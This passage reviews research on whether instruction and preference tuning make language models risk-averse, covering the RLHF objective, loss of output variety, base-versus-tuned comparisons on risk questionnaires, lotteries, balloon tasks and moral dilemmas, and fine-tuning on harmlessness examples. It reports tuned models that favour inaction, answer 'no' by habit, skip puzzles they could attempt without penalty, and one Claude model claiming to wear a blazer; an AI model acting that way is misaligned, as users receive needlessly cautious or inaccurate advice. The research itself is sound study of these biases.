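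In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded each model's internal activations as it answered questions in 275 different roles, then analysed the main ways the roles differed. The largest difference ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, and the models' ordinary behaviour lay almost at the consultants' end. When they repeated the analysis with personality traits, Gemma's ordinary behaviour was closest to "calm" and "methodical", while "flippant" and "impulsive" were among the traits furthest from Qwen's.

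Of the four mechanisms, only this one readily explains both halves of the questionnaire profile, since a studious adviser would plausibly enjoy learning and dislike thrills. Its prediction about gambles is less definite, because a methodical person may calculate the expected value and accept a good bet. If the character explains the model's answers about thrills, low thrill seeking should appear even on topics with no hint of harm, and it should weaken when a researcher moves the model's activations away from the assistant's end.

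### More predictable choices without a preference for safety

Preference tuning can make choices more predictable even if nobody prefers safe answers. To balance reward against drift from the model's earlier behaviour, developers using RLHF look for the probabilities p(y) of each answer y that maximise

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log[p(y) / p_base(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, grows as the new probabilities move away from the old ones, and β sets its weight. Here p_base is the model at the start of preference tuning, which has usually already been instruction-tuned.

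At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total, so r(y) − β log[p(y) / p_base(y)] must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives the formula that *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves:

p_tuned(y) ∝ p_base(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Suppose that before tuning, a model choosing between a certain sum and a gamble takes each half the time. The reward for the certain sum is 0.5 higher, and β is 0.25. Tuning multiplies the odds of choosing the certain sum by exp(0.5 / 0.25) = e² ≈ 7.4, from 1:1 to 7.4:1, so the model now takes it 88% of the time. The model would take the gamble 88% of the time if the gamble's reward were 0.5 higher, and the split would stay even if the rewards were equal.

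*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives typical values of β as 0.01 to 0.1, which would produce a much stronger effect. In the usual model of ratings, a reward gap of 0.5 means that about 62% of raters prefer the first answer. The table shows how often a tuned model would give that answer if it was equally likely to give either one before tuning. The last column assumes ten independent choices.

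| β | Odds multiplied by | Favoured option chosen | Chance of trying the other option at least once in ten choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 62% | 99% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 88% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 99.3% | 6.5% |

A low β here makes choices more predictable, the opposite of its effect in the bandit formulas. Tuning with a low β reduces random exploration by concentrating choices on whatever the reward favours, even if that is gambling. If this mechanism is at work, a tuned model's choices should vary less from run to run, but they need not be safer. If tuning made models choose safer options without making their choices less variable, some other mechanism would have to be responsible.

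In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52%. No number is safer than another, so caution cannot explain this. The model could describe the probabilities correctly in a single answer, but it could not follow them across many answers. When they asked for A 70% of the time and B 30%, it always gave A.

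Researchers disagree about which part of the RLHF objective causes the loss of variety. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL term, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward and treats the KL term as counteracting the loss. In the formula, a higher β, the weight on the KL term, does preserve more variety. Slocum and colleagues object that it also ties the model more closely to its old behaviour, so developers cannot adjust the two separately.

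### Which stage of training removes variety

Researchers also disagree about whether the loss of output diversity comes mainly from preference tuning or from instruction tuning, often called supervised fine-tuning. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes it partly to small, curated sets of example answers, from which a model learns the dominant patterns and neglects rare ones. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, attributes it to DPO, a preference-tuning method. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, argue that the answer depends on the training data.

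They followed two versions of the 7B model Olmo 3 through the same sequence of training stages and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The Think version learned from worked reasoning by two other models, while the Instruct version started from the instruction-tuned Think model and learned from a wider mix of examples. The table shows their results alongside those of Jang and Liu. "Sampling error" is how far the model's actual choices were from the probabilities Jang's team requested, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1.

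| Model and measure | Base | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After further reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, variety remaining | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, variety remaining | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| OLMo-2, sampling error | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Zephyr, questions with the same answer ten times | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% | – |

How much each stage contributes varies by model. Instruction tuning caused most of the damage in the Think version, but in OLMo-2 instruction tuning and DPO contributed about equally. Even in Liu's own figures for Zephyr, instruction tuning accounts for more than a third of the rise. Jang and colleagues also found that sampling error rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in a Mistral model whose developers describe only supervised tuning.

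Some of the loss of variety is harmless, because it comes from a tuned model giving fewer wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues estimate that when they compared only correct answers, 57 to 64% of the narrowing remained on mathematics tasks and less than 10% remained on one programming test. Versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety, but they were much less accurate.

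These results weaken the safety explanation for low exploration, because training on other models' worked reasoning can narrow a model's answers without teaching it anything about harm. They also suggest why models from different developers might share a bias. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) traced two training pipelines and found that different models' answers became more alike in meaning during preference tuning.

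### Explanations that do not require tuning

A base model might already have learned caution from training text such as research on loss aversion. This explanation overlaps with the idea of an assistant character. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same dimensions of character in Gemma's base model as in its tuned version, so tuning may only select a careful adviser that the model had already learned to imitate. Researchers could test this by showing a base model example conversations with a helpful assistant and then asking it about thrills. If it gave the same low ratings as the tuned model, safety tuning would not be needed to explain them.

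A model could also seem cautious because it misjudges probabilities. Such a model may turn down good gambles, but it should also accept some bad ones, and it should make fewer mistakes when it can write out its calculations. If it calculates correctly and still consistently prefers the safe option, its caution must have another explanation.

Questionnaire items that assume the respondent has a body could also produce a difference between base and tuned models even if neither is cautious, because only the tuned model has learned to answer as an AI. However, tuned models do not always answer that way. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model that, while running a vending-machine business, told a customer it was wearing a blazer and tie.

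The table compares what these accounts predict in three situations that researchers can test.

| Account | Base models | Gambles without harmful content | Harmless but exciting topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals spread | No added caution | No change after tuning | Caution where the wording resembles harmful requests |
| Raters reward safe or familiar answers | No added caution | Shift towards the option raters consider sensible | More conventional advice |
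| Assistant character | Cautious mainly when prompted to act as an adviser | Little change if the adviser calculates | Less interest in thrills, even without any hint of danger |
| More predictable choices | More variety between runs | Less variety, with a shift in either direction | More uniform answers, not necessarily cautious ones |
| Cautious text in pretraining | Already cautious | Cautious before and after tuning | Cautious before and after tuning |
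| Poor handling of probabilities | Errors at least as large | Errors in both directions, fewer with written reasoning | No effect |
| Items that need a body | Ratings similar to people's | No effect | Low self-ratings only for physical activities |

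## Models compared before and after tuning

Researchers can test the same model before and after tuning because several developers release both versions. Meta, for example, released Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the assistant made from it. The two are the same size and were pretrained on the same text, so any difference in their answers must come from the later training or from how the researcher asked the questions.

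*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates with a small Ministral 3 model that a base model continues a text instead of replying to it, so the way a question is asked matters. Researchers often show the base model example questions with answers and discard replies that contain no valid choice, but this means the base and tuned versions are tested slightly differently. A base model that picks answer letters at random will also look neither bold nor cautious, so any stable preference in the tuned version will seem to have come from tuning.

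One remedy is to read the model's probabilities directly. Buchanan and Foster did this with the open models in their portfolio study, comparing the probabilities of the letters A and B. The method would also work on base models, but all twelve of their models were tuned releases. Even the tuned Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on continuations other than the two letters.

A released base model and its tuned version differ in everything the developer did after pretraining, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of each training stage, however the models are prompted.

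### Risk tolerance in Llama and Qwen

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) is the fullest comparison of risk attitudes before and after tuning. Wang, Li and Chen gave six open models the Grable and Lytton scale, a 13-item questionnaire from financial planning. Totals run from 13 to 47, and 23 to 28 counts as average risk tolerance. One item offers a game-show contestant a choice of $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. Taking the cash scores 1 and taking the 5% chance scores 4. The 5% chance also has the highest expected value ($5,000), so a model that only maximized expected value would score as risk-tolerant on this item.

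The models answered first under neutral instructions, then while playing a cautious person, such as a retiree who cannot afford losses, and then a bold one, such as an aggressive trader. Each score is an average over 20 runs.

| | Neutral | Cautious role | Aggressive role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.76 | 21.36 | 31.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 25.64 | 14.69 | 42.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 26.92 | 17.92 | 38.16 |
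| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 22.72 | 15.92 | 44.60 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 27.84 | 24.96 | 33.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 24.92 | 21.48 | 31.40 |

Under neutral instructions, the tuned Llama scores 2.1 points lower than its base version, and the tuned Qwen scores 4.2 points lower than its own. Both drops are in the direction the safety explanation predicts, but they are small on a scale with a 34-point range. All four models count as average, though the tuned Qwen does so only because its score of 22.72 rounds up to 23.

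Random answers could account for part of the drop. A respondent who chose at random would average about 30, the middle of the range. If just under half of base Llama's answers were random and the rest matched the tuned model's, it would get its actual score. With the same mixture, it would score about 22 in the cautious role, close to the actual 21.4, but 36 in the aggressive role, well above the actual 31.2. For Qwen, nearly 60% of the base model's answers would have to be random. It would then score 24 in the cautious role, but it actually scored 17.9, so randomness is a poor explanation for Qwen.

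In the role-play results, the aggressive role raised the tuned models' scores much more than the base models', and the cautious role took the tuned models to lower scores than their base versions. Tuning seems to have made the models better at playing whatever part the prompt describes. These results are harder to reconcile with a general reluctance to take risks, which should have made the tuned models respond less to the aggressive role than the base models did.

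### What the lottery choices add

Wang, Li and Chen also gave the models thousands of choices between two lotteries and tested which of ten types of utility function, including the CRRA formula, best predicted each model's choices. Random guessing would predict half the choices correctly.

| | Choices predicted by the best function |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 94% |
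| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 60% |

In both pairs, the tuned model's choices follow a formula more closely. Tuning may make choices more regular, whether safe or risky, or the tuned models may simply understand the question better.

The tuned Llama has an estimated risk-aversion parameter of 3.5 in the function that fits its choices best. This parameter ranks single lotteries as γ does in the CRRA formula. A player with that value would accept about $32 in place of an even chance of $100 or $25, which is worth $62.50 on average. This is strong risk aversion, although the model's questionnaire score was ordinary. The estimate for base Llama is 0.9, with a plausible range from about 0 to 1.9. The researchers had assumed almost the same range before fitting, so the lottery choices provided very little information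 about the base model's attitude to risk.

For Qwen, the estimate of γ went from 0.66 before tuning to 0.56 after. The change is well within the margin of error and points towards slightly more risk-taking, whereas the questionnaire score fell. The Qwen figures also need checking, because some were probably copied from one row to the other. Six of the seven accuracy figures published for each version are identical to two decimal places, and so are all the published figures for how consistently the two versions chose.

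The paper's abstract contrasts instruction-tuned models with models "aligned" by RLHF and reports that the RLHF models fit the formulas less well. The six models cannot support that contrast, because the Llama and Qwen Instruct models had been through both instruction tuning and preference tuning, and DeepSeek trained its distilled Llama to imitate a larger model's answers.

### Preference tuning in both directions

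In a further experiment, Wang, Li and Chen tried to give the models a chosen risk attitude. They labelled pairs of lotteries with the choices implied by a target utility function. Putting up to 40 of these examples in the prompt did not help, but training on them did, both by direct imitation and by DPO. After DPO, the models made the intended choice in 85 to 98% of new lotteries, and DPO beat imitation in 32 of 36 comparisons. With four options instead of two, accuracy was 71 to 94%, compared with 25% for guessing.

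They then repeated the Grable and Lytton questionnaire under neutral instructions.

| | Before this training | After DPO on risk-seeking choices (γ = −5) | After DPO on risk-averse choices (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.76 | 30.92 | 26.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 25.64 | 28.92 | 24.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 26.92 | 29.56 | 26.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 22.72 | 28.14 | 22.46 |

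DPO with risk-seeking examples raised every score by about 3 to 5 points, and DPO with risk-averse examples lowered every score by 0.3 to 1.6 points. DPO therefore moves a model towards the answers preferred in the training data, as the formula for preference tuning implies, and has no built-in tendency towards safety.

The training also affected some kinds of risk more than others. On the DOSPERT questionnaire, a base Qwen model trained on risk-seeking lotteries became more risk-seeking mainly about money, with smaller changes in health, ethics, recreation and social life. Safety training may similarly change mainly how a model responds to harmful requests, but the comparison is loose because developers' safety data cover many more topics than a set of lotteries does.

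### Balloons and slot machines in CogBench

Questionnaires and one-off lotteries do not measure exploration. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) had already compared base and tuned models on exploration and risk-taking, using text versions of seven psychology experiments. It tested 35 models at temperature 0, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and many versions of LLaMA 2, all now several generations old.

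The horizon task measures exploration with two slot machines. The player first sees four payoffs, each from a machine the experimenter picked, and then makes either one choice or six. Exploring might help a player who has six choices, but it has no value for a player who has only one, because they can't use what they learn. If the player has seen one machine three times and the other once, choosing the less familiar machine counts as directed exploration. If the player has seen each machine twice, choosing the one with the lower average counts as random exploration. Both measures compare how often the player makes these choices when they have six choices left and when they have one.

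Most of the well-known models earned more than people while hardly exploring. The exception was LLaMA-2-70-chat, which showed more random exploration than people did, although its untuned base version, LLaMA-2-70, did not. If tuning reduces random exploration, one would expect the opposite. But at a temperature of 0 the replies involve no chance, so "random exploration" is a poor label for what must have been a response to some detail of the prompt other than the average payoffs.

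The Balloon Analogue Risk Task measures risk-taking. The player gains a point for each pump of a balloon but loses all of that balloon's points if it bursts. There are 30 balloons of three types, with a 1 in 8, 1 in 32 or 1 in 128 chance of bursting on the first pump. Coda-Forno and colleagues measured risk-taking by the average number of attempts to inflate.

In the balloon game, models tended towards one extreme or the other, either never taking a risk or never stopping. LLaMA-2-70 and its chat version behaved in opposite ways but performed equally well. This is possible because a player earns nothing by never inflating or by inflating until every balloon bursts. Models had to answer 0 to inflate and 1 to stop, so a model that gave the same digit every time would land at one of the extremes without weighing any risk. The pair shows that tuning can completely change a model's replies in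 this game, but it is poor evidence that tuning makes a model either more cautious or bolder, regardless of which of the two kept inflating.

Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for patterns across all 35 models using regressions that grouped tuned models with the base models they came from. They tested two hypotheses about RLHF, neither of which concerned risk. Models with RLHF behaved more like people overall, with an average distance from human behaviour 11.7% smaller than that of other models, and their confidence matched their accuracy better (a coefficient of 0.46). Open models took fewer risks than proprietary ones (a coefficient of −0.61). The researchers had hypothesised the opposite, because companies may add hidden instructions that encourage caution to proprietary models.

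Five of the six proprietary models had been through RLHF or a similar method that uses an AI's judgements, so this result does not fit the idea that heavily tuned assistants avoid risk. It is weak evidence, though, because most models were at one of two extremes, and the coefficient therefore largely reflects how many in each group never stopped inflating the balloon. The RLHF label is also unreliable, since Coda-Forno and colleagues applied it to two Vicuna models that had been tuned only by supervised training on conversations.

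*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a gambling task. The models gambled more with each generation, and GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as people. Loss aversion fell, and risk aversion showed no reliable change (p = 0.074). All four models are tuned assistants, so the trend cannot show what tuning did to any of them, but the trend would be surprising if tuning always pushed models towards safer bets.

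### Omission bias

The clearest difference between a base model and its tuned version appears in moral dilemmas. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by doing nothing. It is a form of caution that an assistant might plausibly learn, but it differs from risk aversion because doing nothing may be riskier.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the tuned Llama 3.1 with 285 people in the United States. In 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Another nine problems involved a choice between self-interest and the good of others. *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* (404 Media) reports that, on questions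 of this kind, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action, while the models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

In two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the questions so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant not acting. The preference for inaction remained, and most models had a separate bias towards answering "no". On everyday dilemmas from Reddit, the bias towards "no" ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points across the four models, compared with 4.6 in people. A model with this bias can give opposite advice about the same situation if the user reverses the wording of the question.

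To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat version and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the chat version showed both biases strongly and the other two did not. The base model might have seemed unbiased only because its answers were erratic, but Centaur had been trained to answer questions from experiments and still showed neither bias. Fine-tuning therefore does not always produce these biases, and their source is probably something in the chat training.

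The experiment did not separate the stages of chat training, so it does not show which stage was responsible for the biases. Maier told Dolan that they came from efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour, which may be right. A model that learned to refuse too broadly and raters who preferred familiar advice would both fit the results. The experiment also tested only one model family.

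Tuned models also differ widely among themselves. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them on 218 dilemmas, each written in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will kill it to end its suffering if the driver agrees. In the second, the friend will do so unless the driver objects. Answering "no" to both questions leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second, so the answers are alike only in that the driver does nothing.

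| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B and 27B) | 55% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) | 49% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5 (9B and 27B) | 27% | 17% |

The table shows how often each model chose inaction in both versions. GPT-4o-mini did so in 45% of the dilemmas and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 6%, but Gemini chose to act in both versions 23% of the time. Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which a panel of simulated philosophers disagreed, which raised these rates. The average rate was 30%, compared with 17% for a random selection from their full set.

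Models from one family usually go through similar tuning, so the large gap between the two Llama models suggests that ability also matters. Omission bias varied with the prompt. It fell on average when models reasoned step by step or stated a moral principle before answering, and it rose when they gave a tentative answer first and then argued against it. Because "no" means inaction in both versions of every dilemma, the results cannot separate a preference for inaction from a habit of saying "no". Lee and colleagues did not test base models or track the bias across the stages of training.

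### Skipping puzzles for no points

A contributor to an online forum described a simpler and much less formal experiment. They gave chatbots 20 very hard mathematics puzzles, written by another language model, and told the chatbots to score as highly as possible. A right answer earned one point and a wrong answer earned none. In a second version, the chatbots could also skip up to ten puzzles for no points. Skipping could never raise the score, because a wrong answer lost no points.

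Most of the tuned assistants nevertheless skipped two or three puzzles. A base Llama model and Monday, a contrarian chatbot, skipped none. The contributor, who ran the experiment more than 40 times, proposed that RLHF punishes wrong answers and that models therefore learn to avoid failure even when there is no penalty for trying. Models skipped more puzzles when given them one at a time and shown the correct answer after each, which would have shown them how badly they were doing.

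One reader replied that the models might use the skips only because the prompt supplied them, and asked whether they skipped the hardest puzzles. The contributor answered that the models did skip the puzzles they had rated hardest, and that they used more skips when more were available but never all of them. Another reader suggested that the models were too eager to be helpful. The contributor considered whether the models had assumed a hidden penalty for wrong answers, but rejected this because the base model had not skipped.

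That last argument is weak. A base model may ignore an option to skip because it is continuing a list of answers and has not understood the rules. In most quizzes and exams, skipping makes sense only if wrong answers lose points, so a model that understood the prompt better might be more likely to infer a penalty. Developers also train assistants to admit when they do not know an answer, which would encourage skipping without any fear of failure. Skipping also barely lowered the expected score. A model with a 2% chance of solving each puzzle would lose 0.06 expected points by skipping three.

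The experiment included only one family of base models, and the contributor did not publish the full results. Monday's behaviour also suggests that a tuned chatbot doesn't necessarily skip. A better test would show the base model several example games, some with skips and some without, to make sure it understood that it could skip. It would also vary the penalty for a wrong answer, because a model that was weighing risks would skip more as the penalty rose.

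### Where the stages of tuning diverge

The open Olmo 3 models include versions saved after each training stage, so researchers can separate the stages' effects. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often 7B versions gave unsafe answers to harmful requests on two tests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate.

| | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
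| Instruct version, after all stages | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think version, after all stages | 7.6% | 15.3% |

However, DPO, the main preference-tuning stage in these models, raised the rate of unsafe answers in both versions. The study also tested versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. On SORRY-Bench, the one trained to follow instructions gave unsafe answers 10.3% of the time. The one trained on general tasks did so 55.7% of the time, so a stage's name does not reliably predict its effect on safety.

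These figures measure harmful answers, not appetite for risk, but they make the rival explanations easier to test. If caution about gambles comes from safety tuning, it should change with the rate of unsafe answers and ease slightly after DPO. If it comes from choices becoming more predictable, it should increase as variety falls, and Karouzos and colleagues found that variety fell further at the DPO stage in both versions. Ge and colleagues included Olmo 3 versions from several stages in their study of three gambles. A much larger set of gambles could show which pattern risk-taking follows.

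The existing comparisons do not show that tuning makes models cautious in general. Tuning lowered self-reported risk tolerance by 2 to 4 points, whereas telling the tuned models to play an aggressive trader or a similar character raised it by 17 to 22. The lottery results suggest strong risk aversion in the tuned Llama but no clear change in Qwen. Only the moral dilemmas show a marked shift towards caution, and there caution meant inaction rather than avoiding risky bets. Most of the evidence also comes from Llama models, so even the clearer effects may not hold for other developers' models.

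## Fine-tuning experiments on harmlessness and risk-taking

Researchers can better isolate the effect of safety data by training a copy of a model on examples of harmless behaviour and giving the original and the copy the same gambles. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) did this with five models in *AI as Decision-Maker*. They conclude that tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty makes models more risk-averse, and that a 10% rise in a model's ethics score lowers its risk appetite by 2 to 8%. This is the most direct experimental support so far for the safety explanation.

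### Fifty models and five tasks

Before training any models, Ouyang and colleagues measured risk-taking in 50 models available in January 2025, from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to small open models. Each model answered each question 100 times.

| Task | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Calls itself risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving | Share of each answer |
| Questionnaire | Rates its willingness to take risks | 0 to 10 |
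| Gneezy-Potters | Stakes any part of $10 on a gamble | 0 to 10 |
| Eckel-Grossman | Picks one of six lotteries, from a certain 28 to an even chance of 2 or 70 | 1 (safest) to 6 |
| Market allocation | Divides $100 between a share index fund and Treasury bonds | 0 to 10 (all in shares) |

The paper describes each model as having a stable "risk persona" because models mostly kept their rank when the amounts were 10 or 100 times larger. In the market task, a model's original rank explained 73% of the variation in ranks at 10 times the amount and 95% at 100 times. In the two gambling tasks, it explained 45 to 64%.

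Models were less consistent from one task to another. Zephyr 7B's answers were risk-averse 99% of the time when it was asked to describe itself, yet its questionnaire rating of 8.11 was the highest of the 50 models. Baichuan2 7B's rating for willingness to take risks was 0, but it staked $5.90 of its $10, while Gemma 2 9B had a rating of 6.44 and staked nothing. A few published figures also look wrong. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B have identical averages and standard deviations in three tasks, which suggests a copying error. Yi 6B's stakes have a standard deviation of 6.46, which is impossible if every stake was between $0 and $10.

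Ouyang and colleagues then compared the models' risk-taking with their positions in a public safety ranking by the company Enkrypt AI. Models ranked as safer tended to be more cautious, but the correlation was weak. R², the share of variation that one ranking explains in the other, was 0.091 for the questionnaire and 0.084 for the market task, or a correlation of about 0.3 in each case. The researchers took this as a reason to run an experiment, which is reasonable because the models also differ in size, developer and training text.

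As an example, the paper reports that GPT-4 Turbo, which ranks as safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo, is also more risk-averse. GPT-4 Turbo did score lower on the questionnaire, the lotteries and the market task, but it staked more in the Gneezy-Potters gamble ($4.87 against $3.86). It also always described itself as risk-neutral, while GPT-3.5 Turbo usually described itself as risk-averse.

### Training on 178 examples

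The training examples came from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models. Of these examples, 58 were on harmlessness, 59 on helpfulness and 61 on honesty, each with a good and a bad reply to a user. For instance, when a user asks how to build a bomb, the good reply declines. The models learned by imitating the good replies, without reinforcement learning or a reward model.

Most of the detailed results concern Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which Ouyang and colleagues chose because it started with few ethical constraints. Its developer had already instruction-tuned it, although Ouyang and colleagues call it the base model, and the other four starting models were also finished assistants. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a little extra tuning on an assistant, not the effect of turning a base model into one.

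The researchers trained one copy of Mistral on each kind of example and a fourth copy on all 178.

| Mistral 7B | Calls itself risk-averse | Questionnaire | Gneezy-Potters | Eckel-Grossman | Market allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35 of 100 | 6.28 | 5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 |
| Harmless examples only | 100 of 100 | 6.27 | 3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 |
| Helpful examples only | 100 of 100 | 7.02 | 4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 |
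| Honest examples only | 100 of 100 | 6.03 | 3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 |
| All 178 examples | 100 of 100 | 4.05 | 1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 |

The copy trained on all the examples became much more cautious in every task. The other copies showed no clear pattern. Harmlessness examples did not change the questionnaire score and lowered the market allocation only slightly. Helpfulness examples raised both, and honesty examples also raised the market allocation. The full set was about three times as large as any of its parts, so its stronger effect could equally be due to the amount of training or to the combination of virtues.

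The baseline for the direct question is uncertain because the original Mistral answered it differently in this experiment and in the survey of 50 models. In this experiment, it answered "risk-loving" 54 times, "risk-averse" 35 times and never "risk-neutral", and it declined to answer 11 times. In the survey, it answered "risk-neutral" more than half the time and "risk-loving" only 4% of the time. The paper does not explain the difference.

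The original model's lottery choices varied about as much as random picks among the six lotteries would (a standard deviation of 1.74, compared with 1.71). After training on honesty examples or on the full set, the model chose the second-safest lottery in all 100 runs. Part of the change is therefore that its answers became more consistent, which tuning can cause without making a model prefer safety. The clearest example is the copy trained on helpfulness, whose answers in the market task became less variable (the standard deviation fell from 1.52 to 0.63) but riskier.

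### What the Gneezy-Potters gamble is worth

The largest drop came in the Gneezy-Potters gamble, named after the economists who introduced it in 1997. The prompt offers a 67% chance of losing the amount bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times that amount. It does not specify whether a winner also gets the stake back. If a winning dollar brings $2.50 on top of the returned stake, the average gain per dollar is

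0.33 × 2.50 − 0.67 = +$0.155

If the $2.50 includes the stake, the average result is a loss:

0.33 × 1.50 − 0.67 = −$0.175

A player who cares only about expected value should stake all $10 if the bet makes money on average and nothing if it loses money on average. So a model that stakes little may be risk-averse, or it may have estimated that the bet loses money on average.

Two reasoning models in the survey behaved as though they interpreted the prompt one way in some runs and the other way in others. OpenAI's o1-preview staked $4.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.85. That is almost the largest spread possible, so it must have staked close to everything or close to nothing in nearly every run. The stakes of o1-mini were almost as divided. A model that calculated expected value in each run, but under varying interpretations of the prompt, would produce this pattern, although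 other causes are possible.

On the favourable reading, the CRRA formula converts a stake into a level of risk aversion. If only the $10 counts as wealth, a player with risk aversion γ stakes the amount x for which

[(10 + 2.5x) / (10 − x)]^γ = (2.5 × 0.33) / 0.67 ≈ 1.23

A stake of $5.65 gives a γ of 0.12, and a stake of $1.05 gives 0.60. On this reading, tuning raised risk aversion, but 0.60 is still ordinary for people, who averaged between 0.13 and 0.77 in Song and colleagues' four-city study.

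The other tasks give very different values. Someone who picks the second-safest lottery has a γ between about 1.2 and 3.5. For the market task, a standard result in portfolio theory puts the best share of shares at their extra return divided by γ times their variance. With the returns in the prompt, and treating bonds as riskless, that is

(0.0908 − 0.0425) / (γ × 0.1793²) ≈ 1.5 / γ

| Implied γ | Original Mistral | Trained on all 178 examples |
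|---|---|---|
| Gneezy-Potters, favourable reading | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Eckel-Grossman | about 0.5 | 1.2 to 3.5 |
| Market allocation | 2.6 | 4.3 |

Fine-tuning raises γ in every row. But even before fine-tuning, the model's γ is about 20 times higher in the market task than in the Gneezy-Potters gamble, so no single risk attitude explains its answers.

With endowments of $100 and $1,000, the fully trained copy staked nothing. Under the CRRA formula, even a very risk-averse player stakes something on a favourable bet, because a small enough stake carries almost no risk. Staking nothing makes sense if the bet loses money on average, or if the model has learned to avoid anything described as a bet. In the task about shares, the same copy still invested about 37% of its money when the amounts were 10 or 100 times larger.

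### How the 2 to 8% estimate was made

The headline estimate uses all five models: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Mistral. Ouyang and colleagues trained a copy of each on the full set of examples, asked it each risk question 500 times, and fitted the equation

ΔR = α + β × ΔE

ΔR is the copy's risk score minus the original model's average. ΔE is the change in the ethics score, which is the percentage of BIG-bench items on which a model prefers the good reply to the bad one. A negative β means that models whose ethics scores rose more became more cautious.

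The estimates of β were −0.045 for the questionnaire, −0.081 for Gneezy-Potters, −0.051 for Eckel-Grossman and −0.026 for the market task. A rise of ten percentage points in the ethics score goes with a Gneezy-Potters stake that is $0.81 lower, or 8% of the $10, and with a drop of about a quarter of a point on the market task's ten-point scale. These percentages are shares of the scale, not of the model's earlier risk-taking. The Eckel-Grossman lottery scale has only five steps between its ends, so its drop of half a step is 10% of the range, which exceeds the headline figure.

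The regression includes more than 2,000 answers per task but only five values of ΔE, one for each model. The table pools the three kinds of ethics item.

| | Ethics score before | Ethics score after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 92% | −2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79% | 90% | +11 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 65% | 85% | +20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 90% | +37 |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 98% | +47 |

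(The changes use unrounded scores.)

Asking one model 500 times gives a precise estimate of that model's answer, but it adds no information about how other models respond to training. The researchers correctly clustered the standard errors by model to account for this, but with only five models, the usual way of calculating these errors tends to understate the uncertainty.

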